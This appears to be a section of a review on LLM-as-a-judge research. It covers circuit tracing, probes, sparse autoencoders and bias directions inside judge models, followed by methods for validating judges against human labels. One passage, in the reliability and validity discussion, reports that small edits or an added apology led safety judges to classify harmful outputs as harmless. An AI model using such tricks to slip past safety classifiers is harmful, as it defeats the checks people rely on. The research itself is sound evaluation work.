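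To test whether calibration explains why some paraphrases of a judging prompt work better than others, a researcher can remove the judge's skew toward A or B without changing the wording. When token probabilities are available, the researcher can do this by adding a constant to the judge's preference for A or B until each verdict occurs equally often. If the paraphrases then agreed equally well with people, their earlier differences would have come from the skew. If some still did better, the wording must also have changed how the model assessed the answers.

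## What happens inside a model when it judges?

The evidence so far comes from changing a judge's input and observing its verdict, but with an open model, researchers can also examine the computation in between. A language model processes text in several dozen layers. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer adds to them. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the numbers at a single position. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as which of two answers people preferred. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. To find out what affects the verdict, researchers change some activations during a run, let the remaining layers continue, and check whether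 the verdict changes.

### Tracing a verdict

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced how five open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families arrive at a rating. The models rated the grammar of sentences, whether a hypothesis fits a premise, how similar two sentences are, how helpful a chatbot's response is, and how positive a Yelp review is. Each prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5 and ended with "Rating:", so the model had no room to reason first. The tracing works as follows:

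1. Choose two items that deserve opposite ratings, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and put them into the same prompt. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens. Call one "clean" and the other "corrupted".
2. Run both prompts and record the activations. The outcome to explain is the difference in expected rating, which is the same probability-weighted average as the mean read-out.
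3. For each connection between a sending component S and a receiving component R, estimate how much it contributes to that difference: score = (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R. The first factor is how much the sender's output differs between the two prompts. The gradient ∇R is how strongly the expected rating responds to a small change at the receiver.
4. Average over many pairs and keep the strongest connections, at most 200. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, there are about 1.46 million to choose from.
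5. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give the chosen connections their clean values. If the clean rating is 4.6, the corrupted one 1.6 and the repaired one 4.3, the connections recover (4.3 − 1.6) / (4.6 − 1.6) = 90% of the difference.

The fifth step matters because the third step's scores are only estimates. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly all of the difference, while randomly chosen connections recovered almost none of it.

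Feldhus and colleagues then traced the same items with a yes-or-no question or another set of labels instead of the rating scale. They call the connections that appear under both formats the latent evaluator, and those that appear under only one task formatters. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, 9 only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the yes-or-no circuit. Different tasks also shared components, mostly in the middle and late layers. In Gemma-3-12B, any two tasks shared at least about half of their components.

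### Removing the shared part

A component that appears in every task might do something the model needs for any answer. To test this, Feldhus and colleagues set the output of the shared components to zero and gave the models questions that require knowledge instead of judgment. Disabling any part of a network does damage, so they also disabled random sets of components of the same size for comparison. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge.

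| Model | Intact | Shared part removed | Random parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |

In four of the models, removing the shared part did no more harm than removing random parts, and usually much less. Judgment collapsed in the same models when the researchers disrupted the shared connections, so the shared part seems fairly specific to judging.

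Gemma-3-12B is the exception, because without its shared part it did worse than random guessing among four options. Removing three attention heads lowered its score by 16 points, whereas removing three random heads had no effect. The circuits that Feldhus and colleagues traced for factual questions in this model also contained most of its shared part, so it seems to use many of the same components to judge and to check facts. Size can't fully explain this, because the larger Gemma-3-27B kept its accuracy on this test, though it got worse at completing factual sentences.

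The control is weaker than it looks because a random set can include early layers, and disabling those may disrupt all the later ones. Random sets from the same depth would make a fairer comparison. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy after random removal had a standard deviation of 31 points over three trials. The argument also relies on two different interventions. The researchers set components to zero for the knowledge questions, but for the judgment tasks they replaced activations with values from the opposite item, which should push the verdict towards the wrong answer.

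### Why one model gives different verdicts under different formats

Feldhus and colleagues give the example of two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. A shared evaluator with separate formatters would explain this. Suppose the evaluator produces a signal s between −1 and 1. The rating formatter turns it into 3 + 2s, and the yes-or-no formatter writes "Yes" only if s is above 0.3. The same signal of 0.1 then gives both a rating of about 3 and the answer "No".

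To test this account, the researchers recorded the shared part's activations while a model gave a good item a high rating, then inserted them into a yes-or-no prompt about a bad item. If the activations carry the evaluation, the answer should change from "No" to "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, it changed in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and 66% on the fifth, and the model never answered with the rating "5" instead. But across all the models, more than half of the verdicts changed in only 7 of 24 model-task combinations, five of them from Qwen2.5-7B.

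Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to formatters that can't use activations from another format, especially when there are three labels to choose from. The failures could equally mean that the shared components represent the evaluation differently under each format, as they acknowledge. In another experiment, they took the average difference in activations between high-rated and low-rated sentences in the grammar task. Adding twice that difference to Qwen2.5-7B's activations while it rated whether hypotheses fit their premises raised the average rating from 2.75 to 4.94. Both tasks used the 1-to-5 scale, so the added activations might represent a favorable judgment or merely make the model write a high number. When the researchers took the difference from yes-or-no prompts instead, ratings of sentence similarity rose little or fell in all five models. The division into evaluator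 and formatters is therefore well supported for Qwen2.5-7B but still a hypothesis for the other four.

### Information that the verdict leaves out

A judge might give the wrong verdict even though its activations contain what it needed for the right one, if the last stage of the computation can distort its evaluation. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) looked for such cases in LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse answer looks better. The verdicts of 50 open judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. On the benchmark's easy pairs, the median judge reached 89%. Probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6% on the adversarial pairs.

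That comparison favors the probe. A probe learns whatever predicts its training labels, and on these pairs, always picking the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time. A model's activations almost certainly reflect how long each answer is, so a probe could score well using length alone. The judge had no labels from which to learn that shorter answers usually win on this test.

Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore measured nine surface features of the answers, including length, position and formatting. They predicted the activations from these features and trained new probes on what the prediction left unexplained. Accuracy fell to 68.6%. Because a flexible enough classifier can fit noise, they also trained probes on shuffled labels, which reached 50.7%. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%. So the activations contain information about which answer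 is better that the verdicts don't reflect, but the gap is closer to 20 points than to 39. Some of those 20 points could come from surface features they didn't measure.

The gap also varies greatly between benchmarks. In the table, "length alone" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Probe | Difference (points) |
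|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% | +22.3 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% | +39.0 |
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% | +6.4 |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% | +5.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% | +1.5 |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% | +0.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% | +3.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% | −2.7 |

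Probes of a judge's activations help most on benchmarks where length predicts the label. Mukherjee and Sitaram use this pattern as a guide to when probing is worthwhile. They reason that surface cues can mislead judges on these benchmarks, which leaves more for a probe to recover. The same pattern would also appear if the probes mostly learned length. Their controls rule this out as the full explanation, but on RewardBench 2 a probe beat shuffled labels by only 8.6 points after they removed the surface features. On JudgeBench the probe added nothing. The answers there are hard to verify, and the judges probably never computed which one was correct, so a probe had nothing to recover.

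Mukherjee and Sitaram also predicted that probes would bring no benefit when a judge scores one answer at a time, because the judge has no second answer to prefer for its length or position. Results on two sets of scored answers in Indian languages were consistent with this. But the judges' own scores had almost no correlation with the human ones (−0.006 on one set and 0.013 on the other), and the probes' scores had almost none either. If the judges couldn't assess these answers at all, the result is weak evidence about surface cues.

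### Present, influential or used

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three easily confused claims about information in a judge model. Information is **present** if a probe can read it from the activations, **influential** if changing it changes the verdict, and **used** if the judge relied on it to reach its actual verdict. A probe might read the number of commas in an answer even if commas never affected a verdict, so information can be present without being influential or used. It can also be influential without being used, because an intervention can push a model into a state it would never reach by itself.

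The researchers found evidence that activations influence the verdict by copying them from a run in which the two answers had swapped places. In the median judge, this first changed the verdict 58% of the way through the layers. They also applied the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens, but could read the verdict this way only from about 91% of the way through. The middle layers thus already hold something that determines the verdict, in a form that later layers can process but the output step can't yet decode. The depths are approximate because the researchers tried only ten, with 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

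The judges whose verdicts became fixed early were no more likely than the others to benefit from a probe (the correlation was 0.06). The information a probe finds may therefore differ from the information that determines the verdict, and Mukherjee and Sitaram don't claim that the judges used what their probes found.

### Features that track the quality of summaries

A single number in a model's activations is usually hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B as the models scored the 1,600 summaries in SummEval. They recorded the activations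 just before the model wrote its score and looked for features that were active more often on summaries experts had rated highly, or more often on those experts had rated poorly.

Between 42 and 87 features tracked quality for each criterion. With the quality labels shuffled, the same procedure found only 2 to 5. Most were in the later layers. For coherence in Gemma, the four layers examined had 0, 3, 64 and 74, from earliest to latest, which fits where Feldhus and colleagues found a shared evaluator. In seven of eight combinations of judge and criterion, more features marked bad summaries than good ones. That may mean the judges look for flaws, but it could also be because three of the four criteria specify what raters should penalise, and because good summaries outnumber bad ones for most criteria, which makes features for flaws easier to detect.

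The researchers trained a probe on each set of features, then compared the probes' ratings and the judge's own scores with experts' ratings. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha on 320 summaries not used in training.

| Criterion | Gemma's score | Gemma's features | Qwen's score | Qwen's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
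| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

Harsher scoring by the judges may help explain their negative alpha with the experts on fluency. Alpha falls when one rater is consistently harsher than another, even if both rank the summaries in the same order. The prompt included an instruction to penalise formatting problems, and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case, so the judges may have marked down summaries that the experts considered fluent. A probe trained on expert ratings can learn to ignore the missing capitals. Crowd workers' fluency ratings also had a negative alpha with the experts' (−0.39).

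The probes also had a general advantage because they learned how the experts used the scale from 1,280 expert ratings. When Haldar and colleagues fitted the judge's output to the same ratings, its agreement with the experts improved but remained below the probe's. The activations therefore probably contain information about coherence that the score leaves out. This also suggests that reading activations can help when a judge scores one answer at a time, contrary to Mukherjee and Sitaram's prediction.

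The features are hard to interpret. Published descriptions of Gemma's quality features refer to numbers and code, not summaries. One likely reason is that the model is about to write a digit at this point. Feldhus and colleagues found something similar in Gemma-3-12B, including a feature that responds to the digits 1 to 3 and was more active before low grammar ratings. *SparseRM* (2025) looked at a smaller Gemma model's responses to a truthfulness test and found features with clearer meanings, described as "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Negation or disagreement".

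### Directions that carry bias

Biases also show up in a model's activations. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant cues to answers, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Such notes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points on a scale of 1 to 10. For each of three open models, the researchers subtracted the activations for the original answer from those for the altered one, then combined many such differences into a single direction for each type of bias.

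They then added this direction to the judge's activations while it scored an unaltered answer, and the score fell as though the answer contained the cue. When they subtracted the direction while the judge scored an answer with the cue, the score returned to nearly its original level. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

Xu and colleagues built the directions using only cases in which the cue had moved the score by a set margin, so a direction might partly represent "give a lower score" rather than any particular bias. They tested this by swapping in the direction for a different bias. The effect was 2 to 2.5 times smaller than with the matching direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than with a random one. Each direction is therefore partly specific to its bias, but also seems to share a component with the others. They claim only that the directions are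 sufficient to shift scores, not that biased scores normally arise this way.

The directions can also help predict a bad verdict. A simple predictor based on them estimated whether a cue would lower the score on three benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. Its AUC was 0.82, so given one case where the score dropped and one where it didn't, it ranked the first as riskier 82% of the time. A language model that saw only the text had an AUC of 0.63.

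Removing a bias doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction for length in each judge, and removing it eliminated the preference for longer answers but left agreement with human labels unchanged. Position bias depended partly on a few attention heads. Disabling them reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads, and disabling heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced it on others. Self-preference is harder to remove without side effects. In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), steering corrected many verdicts in which a judge had unfairly favoured its own answer, but one way of building the steering direction also overturned many verdicts that had rightly favoured the judge's own answer.

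### Probes as an alternative to prompted verdicts

If the verdict loses information, a designer could read the activations directly instead. Feldhus and colleagues compared four ways of getting a score from the same prompt. One uses a single internal direction, which they found by training on the model's own ratings, without human labels. The table shows each method's Spearman correlation with human labels, averaged over the five models.

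| Method | Sentence similarity | Yelp reviews | Chatbot responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely digit | 0.812 | 0.895 | 0.392 |
| Mean read-out | 0.852 | 0.913 | 0.400 |
| Probe trained on human labels | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.374 |
| Internal direction | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.389 |

The mean read-out did best on two of the three tasks and needs neither training nor access to activations. The probe was clearly better only on sentence similarity. On chatbot responses, it had just 200 labelled examples, too few to train a classifier with thousands of inputs. A designer with access to token probabilities should therefore try the mean read-out before building a probe.

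The evidence for probes is stronger in pairwise comparison. Mukherjee and Sitaram gave several methods the same 256 human labels and tested them with six judges on four benchmarks. The judge's plain verdict was right 56.8% of the time. Prompting the judge to ignore length and position raised accuracy to 61.7%, and a probe reached 68.2%. The probe's advantage came entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where length predicts the label. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, the probe did slightly worse than the other methods.

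A probe can also be trained without human labels. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) used contrast pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in the verdict they state, and looked for a pattern in how the model's activations differed between the two. These unsupervised probes consistently beat prompted verdicts, even after calibration, across several families of open models. They can't learn shortcuts from human labels, but the strongest pattern in the activations could still be a surface cue. Supervised probes did better still when some labels were available.

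Ordinary preferences are harder to read than the adversarial results suggest. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model on 8,000 pairs of chatbot replies from HH-RLHF. A probe picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, compared with 53.2% for a baseline that used reply length and activation size.

It is also uncertain whether probes work on new material. The study of contrast pairs reports that its probes generalise well to other domains. But when Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes on seven of their benchmarks and tested them on the eighth, the probes beat the verdict on only one of the eight. A probe trained on LLMBar may learn to favour short answers, which would make it less accurate where people prefer long ones. A designer using a probe therefore needs labels from the intended task, while a designer using a prompt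 only has to write new instructions.

### What this explains about prompts

The internal evidence is most useful for understanding the part of a prompt that asks for the verdict. If a model evaluates an answer and then converts the evaluation into a digit or a word, changing the scale or format can change the verdict without changing the evaluation. This would explain why judges had trouble rating toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, and why some wordings make a judge choose answer A too often. It may also explain why averaging over the possible scores recovers preferences that are lost when only the most likely digit is used.

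There is much less evidence about why criteria and reference answers help. These should change the evaluation itself, but no study here traced how a model processes the same answer with and without them. Haldar and colleagues come closest. They found different quality features for different criteria and concluded that the judges apply each criterion separately. However, they used experts' coherence ratings to select the features for coherence, and fluency ratings to select those for fluency. Different ratings would pick out different features even if the model's activations were identical under all four prompts. A better test would keep the ratings the same and change only the criterion in the prompt.

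These experiments also don't settle where the signal of quality comes from. A probe could detect familiarity, learned preferences or the result of solving the problem, and its accuracy alone wouldn't show which. According to *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), pretrained models already encode information about preferences. If so, they don't need later training on human preferences to acquire that information, though the training might still teach them to express it in a verdict. Training the same type of probe on a model before and after preference training, and comparing both probes with the model's prompted verdicts, would help separate these effects.

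Large closed models may work differently. Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened on 41 judges but only read the activations of the five with 70 billion parameters or more. Their panel's verdicts were right on JudgeBench 54.5% of the time, while the best closed judges of 2026 exceed 95% under a different scoring rule, which leaves few errors for a probe to correct. Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) avoids this problem for GPT-5.1 by applying sparse autoencoders to embeddings, numerical representations of the texts being judged. This can identify properties of answers that predict GPT-5.1's preferences, but not how the model arrives at them. Most of the evidence also concerns verdicts given immediately. When a judge reasons for hundreds of tokens first, part of the evaluation happens in the written text,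 and a probe at the final position would read a state that already depends on that reasoning.

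## How should a judge be validated before it is relied on?

Designers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels or other evidence they trust more, because reading the judge's activations can't yet show whether it measures the right quality. Many researchers skip this step. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract evaluation methods from 14,171 papers presented at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, and had people check samples of the results. Of the 3,334 papers on open-ended text generation, 679 used a model judge, and only 254 of those (37%) compared the judge with people.

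Vaugrante and Hagendorff quote the 8% as a share of the studies that used a judge, which makes validation look about five times rarer than it was. The correct figure is still low. In 2025, 46% of the papers used a judge and 16% validated one, so about a third of the papers that used a judge validated it. Some of the others may have relied on earlier tests of the same judge. But 179 papers reported both human and model evaluations without comparing them. In 76% of these, humans and models had both evaluated at least one of the same qualities, so many could probably have made the comparison with little extra work.

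### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict on the same material each time, and valid if its verdicts measure the quality they are meant to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take this distinction from measurement theory, which social scientists developed to test measures of abstract things such as democracy or intelligence. Random errors make a judge unreliable, while systematic errors, such as an extra point for every long answer, make it less valid.

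Measurement theory also separates the steps between an idea and a score. "Helpfulness", for example, starts as everything people might mean by the word. A researcher narrows it to a definition, turns the definition into a judging prompt and a scale, and collects scores. A judge can follow its prompt perfectly and still be invalid because the definition left out something important.

Chehbouni and colleagues use a list of seven kinds of validity. The table applies them to a judge.

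| Kind of validity | What it requires of a judge |
|---|---|
| Face | The scores look plausible |
| Content | The criteria cover every relevant part of the quality |
| Convergent | The scores correlate with other measures of the same quality, such as expert ratings |
| Discriminant | The scores don't reflect other qualities, so a fluency score doesn't rise because a summary is relevant |
| Predictive | The scores predict related outcomes, such as whether users solved their problem |
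| Hypothesis | The scores fit what researchers already have good reason to believe |
| Consequential | Using the scores has acceptable effects, so developers don't start padding their answers |

Early studies of judges mostly tested convergent validity by correlating the judges' scores with human ratings. A judge can pass this test and still fail others. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to classify up to 100% of them as harmless. In another experiment, adding an apology could have the same effect. A judge that relies on an apologetic tone may still agree well with people on ordinary replies, because apologies and refusals tend to go together in them.

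Designers can look for such failures by editing the material being judged. Swapping two answers is an invariance test, because the verdict should stay the same. A directional test changes something that should affect the score, such as the dose in a medical answer, and checks that the score moves in the right direction. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), research on judges has adopted invariance tests but not directional ones. This gap is serious because a judge that gives every answer a 3 passes every invariance test.

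The same paper argues that neither reliability nor validity limits the other. That depends on how the terms are defined, since a judge whose verdict on a pair changes at random between runs must be wrong in some of those runs. Definitions also vary between papers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats validity as one of four components of reliability, so judges described as "reliable" in different papers may have passed quite different tests.

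### A labelled sample from the task

The basic test is to draw a random sample of the material the judge will handle, have suitable people label it, and run the judge on the same items. These items must be separate from any the designer used to improve the prompt, because a prompt can fit the quirks of the labels used to develop it. If the judge agrees with the labels on 80 of 100 items, its true rate of agreement is probably between 72% and 88%. A sample of that size is often too small to show which of two good judges is better, though it can reveal a poor one.

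A judge that scores several qualities needs a separate comparison with human raters for each. Yang and colleagues had people read 70 papers that made such comparisons. Correlations were moderately high for overall quality, but the median correlation was near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence.

The result also applies only to the prompt, model and scale that the designer tested. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's grading task, changing the model shifted by up to 56 percentage points the share of errors in which the judge passed a wrong answer. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, so it makes sense to repeat part of the validation periodically.

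Labelling can also change the labellers' standards. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine practitioners who used EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks. EvalGen suggests criteria and generates several judging prompts or short programs for each one. While it does this, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them discover their criteria. They kept refining the criteria as they saw more outputs, and went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

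A study of nine people working on an assigned task can't show how common criteria drift is, but designers can easily allow for it. They can have people grade a pilot batch, revise the criteria until they stop changing, and only then label a fresh sample for validation. Otherwise the first labels may follow a different standard from the last, and the judge will seem to make mistakes whichever standard it follows. Some of the participants' criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen, so a new version of a chatbot may have problems that the old criteria don't cover.

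### The alternative annotator test

A labelled sample gives a rate of agreement, but no general rule says what rate is high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a criterion based on the human annotators themselves. A judge may replace them if it represents the group about as well as a typical member does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

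1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, measure how well that person's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and do the same for the judge's label. With categories, this is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same one.
3. Calculate ρ_f, the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and ρ_h, the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
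4. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. Here ε is an allowance for the fact that the judge is cheaper and faster.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each mark the same 100 chatbot replies as pass or fail, with these made-up results:

| Person left out | Judge matches the others better | Person matches the others better | Equal | ρ_f | ρ_h |
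|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 15 | 76 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Ben | 17 | 15 | 68 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Chloe | 2 | 15 | 83 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The number 15 appears in every row because, with three people and two labels, a person can only beat the judge on replies where all three people agree and the judge doesn't. The test statistic is

t = (ρ_h − ρ_f − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. For Ana, s is 0.49. With an allowance of 0.2, t is (0.06 − 0.2) / 0.049 = −2.9, which is a clear win for the judge. It also wins against Ben. Against Chloe it narrowly fails, with a p-value of 0.039 where the correction requires about 0.027. Two wins out of three is enough to pass. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge wins against nobody and fails.

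Whether a judge passes therefore depends heavily on the allowance. In Calderon and colleagues' data, nearly all judges passed when it was above 0.3 and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. They suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. A designer should choose the value before seeing the results. A judge that passes may be somewhat worse than a person and still be worth using for its price.

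One study tested six models on ten datasets. GPT-4o passed the test on six of them with a plain prompt, but no model passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. Most MT-Bench items had only two annotators, so leaving one out left a single person for comparison. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour but struggled with shape.

A judge can pass the test by copying the most common label, even if it can't tell a good summary from a bad one. In SummEval, experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency with the article. Mistral 7B passed on this criterion because it also gave mostly 5s, although its scores on SummEval as a whole had a correlation of only 0.12 with human scores. Most of the other models gave a 5 about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, and a designer can also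 report a chance-corrected measure of agreement. Adding four worked examples to the prompt brought GPT-4o-mini's scores closer to the human distribution and raised the share of annotators it beat from zero to an average of 77%.

Weak annotators can also make a judge look good. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed, and to use a small allowance when agreement is low. They suggest that a designer with only one trusted expert treat that expert's labels as correct and test whether the judge or a group of non-experts matches them better.

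In many projects, different people label different items, which makes it hard to compare the judge with each person. *AltRA-Test* (2026) avoids this problem by repeatedly drawing a few human labels for each item, replacing one with the judge's label, and testing whether agreement in the mixed group is at least about as high as in the all-human group. About 100 items are often enough for the test. On real data, judges passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

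### When several ratings are defensible

These tests treat agreement with people as the goal, but sometimes more than one rating is reasonable. A comment may be toxic in one cultural context and harmless in another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such tasks indeterminate. Most validation studies make each rater pick one option, then combine the picks into a single "correct" label.

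Suppose 20% of people think only "toxic" is a defensible label for a comment, 30% think only "not toxic" is, and 50% would accept either. If those who accept either pick "toxic" one time in five, then 20% + 10% = 30% of people choose it, and the majority label is "not toxic". If a judge has the same distribution of views but picks "toxic" four times in five when it would accept either, it chooses "toxic" 20% + 40% = 60% of the time. A standard validation would usually count this as an error, although the judge differs from people only in how often it picks "toxic" when it would accept either label.

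Guerdan and colleagues describe the general case as

O = F(Eθ)

where θ is how common each set of acceptable options is among raters who consider the item carefully, E describes careless errors, F describes how people pick one option from their set, and O is the distribution of recorded labels. The usual data contain only O. The same O can come from real disagreement, inattention or the forced choice, and these have different implications for a judge.

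The difference matters when someone acts on the ratings. In the example, only 30% of people choose "toxic", but 70% would accept it. A cautious platform might want to hide any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, but if it relied on the forced choices, it would leave this one up. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge they selected with a common validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several acceptable ratings.

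Designers can avoid much of the problem by asking raters to mark every option they consider reasonable, or by adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use. This requires collecting new labels, because the recorded picks don't show what else a rater would have accepted. It is unnecessary where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

### A minimum protocol

Norman and colleagues turned the results of their large comparison into five steps to take before using a judge:

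1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha as the main result, with raw agreement only as a supplement.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report how strongly the judge favours one position.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching turned off so that the software can't simply return a stored reply.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
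5. If agreement between runs is above 0.95, check that the position bias score is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The fifth step identifies judges such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.988 for agreement between runs but 0.125 for position bias. Both thresholds are rules of thumb. The share of verdicts that change when the order of the answers is swapped is also worth reporting.

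These steps take little effort and would expose many poor judges, but none of them uses the designer's own material. A judge's rank can change a lot between benchmarks, so it may change again on the designer's task. The protocol is best used to shortlist judges, which the designer then tests on a labelled sample from that task.

### Agreement among judges

Human labels are expensive, so a designer may compare judges with one another instead. If several judges disagree about part of a rubric, that part may be unclear, and clearer wording might improve their verdicts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim tested this idea in October 2026 with three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as judges.

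An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the rubrics for news summaries and chatbot replies into separate clauses. HealthBench's medical criteria were already separate. The five judges applied every clause to a small set of items, and Han and Kim selected the clauses the judges disagreed on most, up to half of each rubric and never more than five. The editor rewrote each selected clause after seeing the disputed items and the judges' reasons. As a control, it rewrote the same number of randomly chosen clauses from the rest of the rubric. No human labels influenced the edits.

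The table shows how much the judges agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) and how well their combined verdict matched human labels. The measure of that match is Kendall's correlation for SummEval, Spearman's correlation for the chatbot replies, and macro F1 for HealthBench. Macro F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

| Test set | Measure | Original rubric | Disputed clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
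|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Between judges | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| SummEval | With experts | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench | Between judges | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench | With physicians | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Chatbot replies | Between judges | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| Chatbot replies | With annotators | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement between the judges (alpha) by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting other clauses had almost no effect, so the gain came from targeting the disagreements. The judges' agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a small gain or loss remains possible. On the other two test sets, no change met the conditions Han and Kim had set in advance. Only 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria changed, and these applied to 15% of the items,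 which may have hidden an effect there.

On all three test sets, the judges agreed less with people after the disputed clauses were rewritten than after the other clauses were, though chance could explain each difference. Han and Kim attribute this to the editor not knowing which reading of an unclear clause the human raters had in mind. The editor may choose a different reading, which all the judges will then follow. The editor and three of the judges were Claude models, which may have made it easier for the edits to make the judges agree with each other.

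In a preliminary check, two judges agreed on a verdict that was clearly wrong. One HealthBench criterion is met only if a response doesn't ask the user for more information, but both judges decided that a response made up entirely of questions met it. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, then gave the opposite verdict.

Agreement among judges therefore can't validate them, though disagreement still helps identify unclear clauses. Han and Kim recommend using a few human labels or the original annotators' instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

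### Estimating the reliability of a single verdict

Validation on a sample shows how often a judge is right on average, but a designer may also want to know which verdicts a person should check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate this for a panel of judges without human labels. They first show the judges each pair of answers under several conditions, such as with the answers swapped or with a stricter rubric. They then fit a model to the probability p that a judge gives to answer A:

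logit(p) = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc

The logit converts a probability into a number that can be positive or negative. Here q_i is the panel's underlying preference on item i, a_j is how strongly judge j responds to it, and b_j is judge j's general leaning towards A. The last two terms are the effect of condition c on all the judges and its extra effect on judge j.

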